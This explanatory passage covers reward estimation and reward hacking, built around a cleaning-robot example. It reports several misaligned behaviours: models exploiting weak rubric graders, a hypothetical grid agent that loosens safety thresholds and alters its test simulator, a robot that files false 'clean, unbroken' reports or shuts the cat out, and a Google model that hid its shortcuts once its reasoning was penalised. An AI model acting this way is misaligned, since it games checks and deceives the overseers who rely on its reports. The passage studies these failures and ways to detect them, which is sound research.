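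### Finding the attributes automatically

Go and colleagues wrote their attributes by hand and suggested that language models might find them instead. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, built a system that does this:

1. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and proposes five attributes that set it apart.
2. The system groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group.
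3. It discards any attribute that is present in fewer than 5% of the texts.
4. It repeatedly adds whichever remaining attribute most helps a second language model predict the original texts.

The researchers ran this on 1,000 preferred responses from each of Go and colleagues' two datasets and kept 50 attributes per dataset. GPT-4 then scored responses on these attributes, and the researchers used regression to fit weights to people's choices, much as before. In the next table, accuracy is the share of people's choices that the model predicted correctly. The win rate is again how often a selected response beats a random one, this time as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

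| Attributes | Accuracy, chatbot data | Win rate, chatbot data | Accuracy, forum data | Win rate, forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by hand | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

On the chatbot data, 50 automatic attributes predicted choices slightly less well than 14 written by hand. On the forum data, 14 automatic attributes did as well as the handwritten ones, and 50 did better. But the model that predicted held-out forum choices most accurately also had the lowest win rate when GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses it selected, so accuracy alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a reward function there.

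This method has three weaknesses as a source of attributes for a reward. The 5% rule discards rare but serious failures, such as the cleaning robot leaving the front door open once in 1,000 sessions. Because the researchers looked only at preferred responses, their system could easily miss faults that appear mainly in rejected ones. An attribute that helps to reconstruct a text, such as its topic, may also be unrelated to how much people like the text.

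It is still an easy way to draw up the long list that a user then cuts down. A designer could also adapt the first step to look for hidden factors, by showing the language model several responses that have the same report but very different ratings and asking what else distinguishes them.

### Learning a new user's weights from 30 answers

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn the attributes from people's choices and give each person separate weights. The reward for user h is

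r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + w_h2 φ₂(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y),

where x is the question, y is the response, and a neural network computes the attributes φ₁ to φ_d. During training, the system learns the network and every rater's weights together from comparisons. When a new user arrives, it freezes the network and fits only the new weights, often 32 of them. This is again a logistic regression, which has no misleading local solutions to get stuck in.

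The researchers tested this with simulated users. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked every feature, giving 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. The system was given only the users' choices and had to find useful attributes itself. After training, it adapted well to 500 new users with 30 comparisons from each, and more comparisons helped only slightly.

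With ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance, but both are old models now, and a liking for adverbs is an unusual preference to infer. A more informative comparison used attributes from an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between raters. Fitting personal weights to those attributes did no better than using the same reward for everybody, apparently because training on the average opinion had discarded the information that distinguishes one user from another.

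Barreto and colleagues then replaced the simulated users with existing reward models, each trained on the preferences of a group of real people. They held out one reward model at a time and gave the system 50 of that model's choices. The personalised rewards matched or beat the general reward in most cases. Individual people may differ from one another more than these groups do, which would make personal weights more useful. But people also make mistakes and change their minds.

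The paper also gives advice on how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. If m raters each make n comparisons, the uncertainty in the measured performance depends on

(variance within raters / n + variance between raters) / m.

Suppose the variance within raters is 0.2 and the variance between them is 0.05. If 100 raters make ten comparisons each, the variance of the average is 0.0007. If 1,000 raters make one each, it is 0.00025. With only 100 raters, it cannot fall below 0.0005, however many comparisons they make. In practice, each rater has to make several comparisons because the system must also learn each rater's weights.

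For the cleaning robot, this would suit a manufacturer with thousands of customers, which could learn the attributes from existing households and ask each new household about 30 questions. However, learned attributes have no names, so a user who could object to the weight on "cat shut out" would have no way to judge the weight on "attribute 17". Barreto and colleagues note that designers can add handwritten attributes to the learned ones, so the most important attributes could still have names.

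### Rubrics as training rewards

These systems predict judgments or pick the best of several responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, go further and train a language model on attribute-based rewards. They write a separate rubric for each question, with criteria such as "states a safe dose". A second language model, the grader, checks which criteria a response meets. The reward is

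r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.

A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer, and labels each one "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall". The researchers chose the weights for those labels (1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9) rather than deriving them from ratings. A pitfall criterion describes a mistake, and a response meets it by avoiding that mistake. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, and a response meets only the essential and pitfall ones, its reward is (1.0 + 0.9)/2.9 = 0.66.

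The method that trains an agent is therefore the one that fits nothing to human feedback:

| System | Who chooses the attributes | What sets the weights | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Researchers | Ratings from 1 to 4 | Predicting satisfaction |
| Go and colleagues | Researchers | Pairwise choices | Picking the best response |
| Bravansky and colleagues | Language models | Pairwise choices | Picking the best response |
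| Barreto and colleagues | A trained network | Pairwise choices, mostly simulated | Picking the best response |
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model, for each question | The researchers' judgment | Training a language model |

In a variant, Gunjal and colleagues let the grader read the whole rubric and give one overall score from 1 to 10, which avoids numerical weights. This usually worked better than the weighted sum, but it is harder to inspect.

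The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark for which physicians wrote the criteria:

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
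| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Grading with rubrics was clearly better than asking a grader for an overall score without guidance. However, much of that gain came from the reference answers, because showing the grader a reference answer worked almost as well as using a rubric written without one.

GPT-4o-mini graded the responses both during training and in the researchers' main evaluations, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model learning to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is less of a concern for results on a multiple-choice science test, where each question has a fixed answer. Training with rubrics improved scores on that test by up to a relative 7% over training with scores the grader gave without a rubric.

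Rubrics can also work alongside rewards that a program can check exactly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes research that used exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and reports that this mixture did better than either kind of reward alone.

### Could ratings set the weights?

Gunjal and colleagues leave learned weights to future work. A designer could estimate one weight for each of the four labels. A separate weight for every criterion would be impractical, because each question has its own criteria and few of them recur. People would rate a few hundred responses without seeing the rubrics, which should be plenty to estimate four weights and a constant. A regression would then predict their ratings from the shares of essential, important, optional and pitfall criteria that each response met.

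The benefit might be small. When the researchers removed the labels, the trained model's score on HealthBench rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. In this test, having a wide range of criteria mattered more than weighting them precisely. Ratings would be more useful for showing that a rubric omits something people care about, which no choice of weights can fix.

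### How rubric rewards fail

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for mistakes by the grader and gaps in the rubric. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models then checked the same responses against the same rubrics, without affecting training.

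At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the trained model had just started to earn credit and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected, giving more weight to more important criteria.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the checkers' scores levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still improving at the end of training.

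Correcting a reward with error rates from a single audit is risky because those rates can change during training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit for about 10% of all medical criteria. A correction based on that figure would have become steadily less accurate, because training rewarded the kinds of response that GPT-4o-mini misjudged.

The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion that required several things. For example, a grader might pass a response that names the right formula when the criterion also requires applying it. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response only implied. In the other 29%, the response covered the right topic without making the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting each compound criterion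 into separate ones should remove many of the errors in the largest group.

Training with the strong grader didn't solve the other problem. Judge models that used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while those without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded a response for including something, and the rubric didn't measure the accuracy of the rest, so adding claims could raise the reward even when some of them were false.

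Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using other graders. They have the model write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the model learns to write that way unprompted. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked. Under the weak grader, the training reward did not indicate when those scores had peaked.

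In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study reward hacking in more controlled conditions by giving a grader known biases. They can then see when a model in training begins to exploit each bias, and test whether an AI agent can identify that moment from the training logs.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger grader. A widening gap is better evidence of exploitation than a large one, because a grader that is always 5 points too generous adds the same amount to the gap throughout training. To reduce exploitation, the method leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its responses to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts, and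 presents this as an addition to such remedies.

Ratings are another check on the rubric. People can rate a random sample of responses from before and after training, without seeing the criteria or knowing which model wrote which response. If the rubric reward has risen but the average rating has fallen, the designer can look for responses with high rewards and low ratings, ask the raters what was wrong with those responses, and consider adding criteria based on their answers.

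## What happens when an agent maximises the estimated reward

During the trials, the robot shut the cat outside in one fifth of the sessions where the floor ended up clean and nothing broke. The table's entry of 80 was correct for that behaviour, but training can change the behaviour. Suppose the robot works faster without the cat in the way, so it finishes the floor in 95% of sessions with the cat shut out but only 80% with the cat indoors. Suppose also that nothing breaks, and that dirty sessions are worth 50 whether the cat is in or out.

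| | Average reward | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 |
| Cat shut out | 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 50 = 78.5 | 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 50 = 40.5 |

Shutting the cat out raises the robot's reward by 4.5 points and lowers the user's utility by 41.5. Training reinforces behaviour that increases reward, so the robot will shut the cat out more often. If it does so in four out of five of its clean, unbroken sessions after training, their average utility is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50, no better than that of dirty sessions, but the table still assigns them a reward of 80.

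An accurate average can therefore be a bad target when hidden factors hurt the user and help the agent earn reward. Here, the cat ends up outside 80% of the time after training, up from 20%, and the user loses 50 points each time, so the reward is too high by 0.6 × 50 = 30 points. If shutting the cat out had slowed the robot down, training would have made it rarer, and the average value of a clean session would have risen to as much as 90 points.

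### Rewards that omit an attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions this kind of damage is unavoidable. Their model has four main premises:

- The user's utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises with each one.
- Resources are limited, so the robot cannot keep raising every attribute at once.
- The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those.
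- The robot keeps optimising until the reward is as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. That would increase its reward, so the state would not be final.

The minimum might be tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the result is disastrous. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must eventually be either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Utility then falls below any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

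Their example is a system that recommends content. The user cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose those two start at 2 each, the other two start at 6.8 each, and none can go below 0:

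| Stage | Rewarded attributes | Omitted attributes | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6.8 each | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The user's utility rises at first, which makes the later losses easy to miss. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculation, utility eventually fell below its starting level no matter which two attributes the reward included.

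Estimating the reward from ratings does not avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem covers every continuous reward that rises with the reported attributes and ignores the rest. But the cleaning robot does not meet all the theorem's premises, because its floor attribute has only two levels. Once the floor counts as clean, the robot gains no reward by sacrificing anything else to make it cleaner. Coarse levels are therefore a safeguard here, although they are a drawback when the designer wants better work.

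The other premises can fail too. Some omitted attributes don't compete with the rewarded ones. For example, a cleaner floor may also mean less sneezing. An hour outside for the cat lowers the user's utility by 50 points and no more, so utility cannot fall without limit. Training also usually stops well short of the highest possible reward. But the step in the proof where the agent trades a little of something omitted for a little more reward still applies to the robot, because it makes that trade when it shuts the cat out.

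### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general argument about rewards that depend only on outcomes, as the robot's table does. They consider an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected reward. They argue that if the reward is fixed in advance, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an impractical amount of information about what people want.

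One definition of catastrophe compares an agent that lacks skill with an agent that lacks the right goal. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels, so under this definition the danger comes from competence.

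Let V be the threshold and v the value of optimising the best reward chosen without any knowledge of the user, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To keep performance above the threshold, the reward must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

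bits of information about the true utilities. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the requirement is 4 billion bits. The robot's table has four entries, and if each is a whole number from 0 to 100, they contain at most 27 bits. The table with 262,144 cells would contain at most 1.7 million.

The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent may be unable to reach it. The reward has to rank enough safe outcomes above the unsafe ones that at least one of them is attainable. A capable agent will find any unsafe outcome that the reward ranks too high.

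Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could patch this fault once somebody spotted it, but there are too many possible faults to list beforehand.

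The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the utility of each outcome is independent of every other, so knowing how a user feels about a broken vase doesn't help predict how they feel about a broken lamp. Real preferences are far more regular, which is why fitted reward models work at all. The second is that what the agent can achieve is unrelated to what the user wants.

A second theorem allows some regularity by grouping outcomes that have the same utility. The groups resemble the cells of a reward table, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny. For the cleaning robot, p would be close to 1, since nearly any flat can end up clean and unbroken, and the requirement falls to about 4 bits. The result is therefore a much stronger warning about agents with a vast range of possible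 plans than about a household robot, provided that the report covers what the user cares about.

The paper's last theorem is more hopeful, showing that however little information the designer can convey, some reward and some limited amount of optimisation together do better than an uninformed policy. This holds as long as the uninformed policies that look equally good beforehand are not all equally good in fact. The theorem proves that a suitable limit on optimisation exists but doesn't give its value.

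### Over-optimisation in training runs

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward but makes the results worse. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) measured this while training an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini assigned the rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same test answers.

Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising and reached 72%. By step 600, the model was worse than it had been at step 240. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out about half of the grading criteria reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

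The stronger judge could be mistaken as well, so tests with known answers are useful. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 questions that it had not seen in training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 changed in the other direction. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon. A smaller set of 84 questions shows how early the decline began:

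| Training step (of 476) | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another case from a training log. The reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The model had learned to look busy, well sourced and tidy. Doubling the maximum length didn't help, because the problem was the reward.

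Sometimes the agent exploits a simple error in the estimated reward. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The model trained against it apologised persistently until the optimisation collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that as they optimised more strongly against a reward model, the reward kept rising while the quality of the results peaked and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the gap between the two followed predictable formulas. But the measure of quality was itself a fixed model standing in for human judgments, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, so the formulas may not hold for real people.

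Over-optimisation doesn't always follow this curve. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues found that true quality can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The size of the errors matters less than whether the agent can get a higher estimated reward by seeking them out. For example, an error that is the same for every option does no harm when an agent picks the best of many, because it doesn't change their ranking.

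A very small error in the reward can be enough to make an agent neglect the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that give a little credit for a means to that goal. Suppose the robot gets 100 points for cleaning a flat, which it can do once every 40 steps, and a designer adds 5 points for every step with a full battery. Cleaning earns 2.5 points per step on average and sitting on the charger earns 5, so the robot never leaves the charger, even though the mistaken reward is a twentieth of the reward for cleaning. Ratings of individual moments could introduce such an error through the double counting that Regan and Boutilier warned about.

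### When the agent writes the reports

So far, the robot's reports have been honest. The table's averages already account for honest mistakes, but not for mistakes that training encourages. A robot that has cleaned the floor and smashed a vase gets 20 points if it reports the breakage and 80 if it doesn't. If it sometimes misses a breakage by chance, training will reward those sessions more, and whatever made it miss the breakage will become more common, even if the robot has no intention to deceive.

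The policy with the highest estimated reward would be to stay in the dock and report "clean, unbroken" every time. In the trials, the user rated the flat independently of the report, so a false report couldn't improve the rating. During training there is often no rating, and the reward depends only on the report and the table, so a false report can increase it.

A designer could even run the trials without the flat. An agent that plans ahead would describe possible futures, a person would assign a utility to each description, and the agent would choose the plan with the highest utility. To save the person's time, the agent could learn a fast approximation of their answers and ask only about uncertain or important cases. Plans could then be evaluated before anyone carries them out, which isn't possible with ratings of finished sessions.

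No description can contain an entire future, so the machine has to leave things out. A description may therefore earn a high value either because the plan is good or because the description omits what is bad about it. For example, "The floor will be spotless by noon" may be true and attractive but omit that the plan leaves the cat on the balcony.

One answer is to let people refuse to rate a description that is too vague or too complicated. The robot would then have to say what happens to the cat before it could get a value for its plan. This helps only when the person notices that something is missing. If refusals delay the agent, training may favour descriptions that seem complete over those that are. The person also has to know which questions to ask, and Bond and colleagues' results suggest that people often won't.

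The machine's internal concepts may also differ from human ones. It may have no concept corresponding to "the cat is distressed", and translating from its own concepts could lose the distinction that matters. If users refused to rate descriptions they couldn't understand, this would push the machine towards familiar words, but it might not use those words as people do.

A better answer is to reward the describing part of the system for accuracy. The user rates the description beforehand and the real outcome afterwards, and the describer gets more reward the closer the two ratings are, so it gains nothing from flattery. But this covers only consequences that the user eventually notices. Also, if the same system chooses the plans, it can improve its accuracy by making every outcome predictably mediocre.

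### What happened when Google's training penalised a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

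During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

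The robot is in a similar position, because the information people use to monitor it also affects its reward. In both cases, training can improve the record without improving the behaviour. Someone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that Google's model was becoming more honest.

Misreporting is easier to catch in an attribute report than in written reasoning. A model can leave something out of free text without stating anything false, but the report has a fixed field for "something broken", so the robot must give an answer that somebody can check by looking at the flat. However, the robot's incentive to misreport could be much stronger. Google's penalty affected the reasoning by accident and was only one influence on the reward, whereas the robot's report determines its entire reward. Google's figures show that such pressure can have an effect, but we can't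 use them to predict how large it would be for a robot.

### Separating the reporter from the agent

The most direct remedy is to have another machine write the reports, such as a ceiling camera whose software isn't rewarded when the robot does well. Training the robot then leaves the reporting software unchanged. But it may still teach the robot to create situations that the camera reports incorrectly, for example by pushing the pieces of a vase behind the sofa. Mahmoud and colleagues studied graders that were separate from the models being trained, and the models still learned to exploit the weaker grader's mistakes.

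A more capable reporter is harder to fool but costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every response in training. The designer can instead have an expensive reporter or a person check a random sample, and penalise false reports.

Suppose someone checks a fraction q of the sessions and always discovers a hidden breakage. An honest report of a clean but broken session earns 20. A false one earns 80 if nobody checks, and 20 minus a penalty F if somebody does. Honesty pays at least as well if

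F ≥ 60 × (1 − q)/q.

The penalty has to be at least 540 points if the auditor checks one session in ten, and at least 180 if the auditor checks one in four. If the auditor misses half of the hidden breakages, q is effectively halved and the penalty has to rise. Large penalties for rare events also make training less stable, and a robot that misses one breakage in ten by honest mistake would occasionally lose hundreds of points.

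None of this helps the cat, because an independent reporter would truthfully describe the session as clean and unbroken, and the table would still give it a reward of 80.

### Fresh ratings and held-out ratings

The change does show up if the user rates sessions run under the new policy. When the cat is outside in four out of five sessions, ratings in the clean, unbroken cell average 50, with a standard deviation of about 21. The mean of ten such ratings has a standard error of 6.5, so a fall from 80 to 50 would be unmistakable.

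If the designer replaces 80 with the new average of 50, the table gives clean floors the same value as dirty ones, and the robot loses its reason to clean. It still has no specific reason to let the cat in. If its behaviour then drifts back to what it was in the trials, the entry of 50 will be too low. The designer has to work out from the individual ratings why the average fell, and add the cat to the report.

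False reports can also undermine new ratings. If the robot reports every session as "clean, unbroken", the new average rating in that cell is the average over all sessions. The robot no longer gets an undeserved 80 for lying, but it gets the same estimated reward for good work as for bad work.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the reward can work under favourable conditions. At each update, the reward includes the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement quality. Optimising them raises utility until all four attributes reach 5. The designer should then stop or choose different attributes.

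The proof requires the reward to be updated often relative to how fast the robot changes the world. The robot must also be efficient, meaning it never lowers an omitted attribute without using what it gains to raise a rewarded one. If it could waste resources freely, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. At each update, someone must also know which attributes matter most, including those missing from the current reward.

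*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead adapts the reward model continuously, using the internal states of the model being trained. This makes it harder for that model to exploit any one pattern for long, but it cannot replace new information about what people want.

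The designer should keep some fresh ratings out of training and use them to detect problems. Each week, the designer picks a few sessions at random, has the user rate them, and compares the average rating with the average reward for the same sessions. If the robot's rewards average 77 and the ratings average 50, something has gone wrong, although the cause may still be unknown.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that developers usually watch the reward and how far the model has moved from its starting point during training, and both can look normal while quality declines. Developers often skip a separate evaluation of quality or run it only at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends combining held-out human judgments with deliberately difficult prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

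An alarm of this kind misses some failures. The user can't give a low rating to dust they never see, and ten ratings a week will almost certainly miss something that happens once in 1,000 sessions. If the first serious failure is irreversible, the alarm comes too late. If a designer repeatedly picks the version of the robot with the best held-out ratings, they are also optimising those ratings and need another set to check the result.

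### Cautious values for rare cells

Maximising the estimated reward can lead to bad choices even when there are no hidden factors, because the agent will favour cells whose averages are too high by chance. Suppose 100 rarely seen cells are all truly worth 50, and each estimate has a standard error of 10. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 75. If a familiar cell is accurately estimated at 70, the agent will still choose the rare one, which is worth 20 points less to the user.

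A simple precaution is to subtract two standard errors from every entry. The highest rare cell then gets about 55. The familiar cell, with a standard error of 1, gets 68, so the agent chooses it. An empty cell should start with a value that the user would accept as a pessimistic guess.

A cautious agent will avoid some rare cells that are actually excellent. The designer can recover part of this loss by collecting more ratings in promising cells before training. Standard errors also measure only chance error under the conditions of the trials. The clean, unbroken cell has the most ratings, so this precaution barely lowers its entry, which is the one the robot exploits by shutting the cat out.

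### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

An agent can aim for a range of acceptable results instead of the highest reward. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this approach with a request to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for no more than €1 each. The agent doesn't combine fruit and money into one score, and buying twenty apples would count as a failure.

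The agent first works out which expected results would still be achievable after each action. It then chooses at random among suitable actions, with probabilities that keep the expected result within the acceptable range. After each action, it adjusts the range to reflect what has happened so far and repeats the process. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected result will be acceptable if the range originally requested was feasible.

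The guarantee requires a complete and correct model of how the world responds to each action. The model must have a finite number of states, and the agent must never return to a state it has left. A simple planning problem can meet these conditions, but the robot has no exact model of the flat or the cat.

A target also allows harmful ways of reaching it. Suppose the robot aims for an average reward of 74. Working with the cat indoors achieves this exactly and gives the user 82. But the robot could also shut the cat out in 84% of sessions and do nothing in the rest, because 0.84 × 78.5 + 0.16 × 50 is also about 74. The user would get an average of only 42. Both policies meet the target, so the reward doesn't distinguish them.

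The advantage of a target is that the agent can choose among acceptable policies by other criteria. Dima and colleagues discuss several criteria intended to make behaviour more conservative. For the robot, the designer might prefer the policy that differs least from the one in the trials. That would favour leaving the cat indoors without anyone having to specify it.

Quantilizers, an earlier design that Dima and colleagues compare with their own, have this preference built in. A quantilizer takes a set of ordinary actions, ranks them by expected reward, and chooses at random from the top few per cent. Suppose the robot draws at random from the top half of its trial sessions. Since the cat was outside in 20% of all sessions, it can be outside in at most 40% of the selected ones. In that worst case, clean, unbroken sessions are worth an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70, compared with 50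 for the fully trained robot. If the robot drew from the top tenth, the cat could be outside every time.
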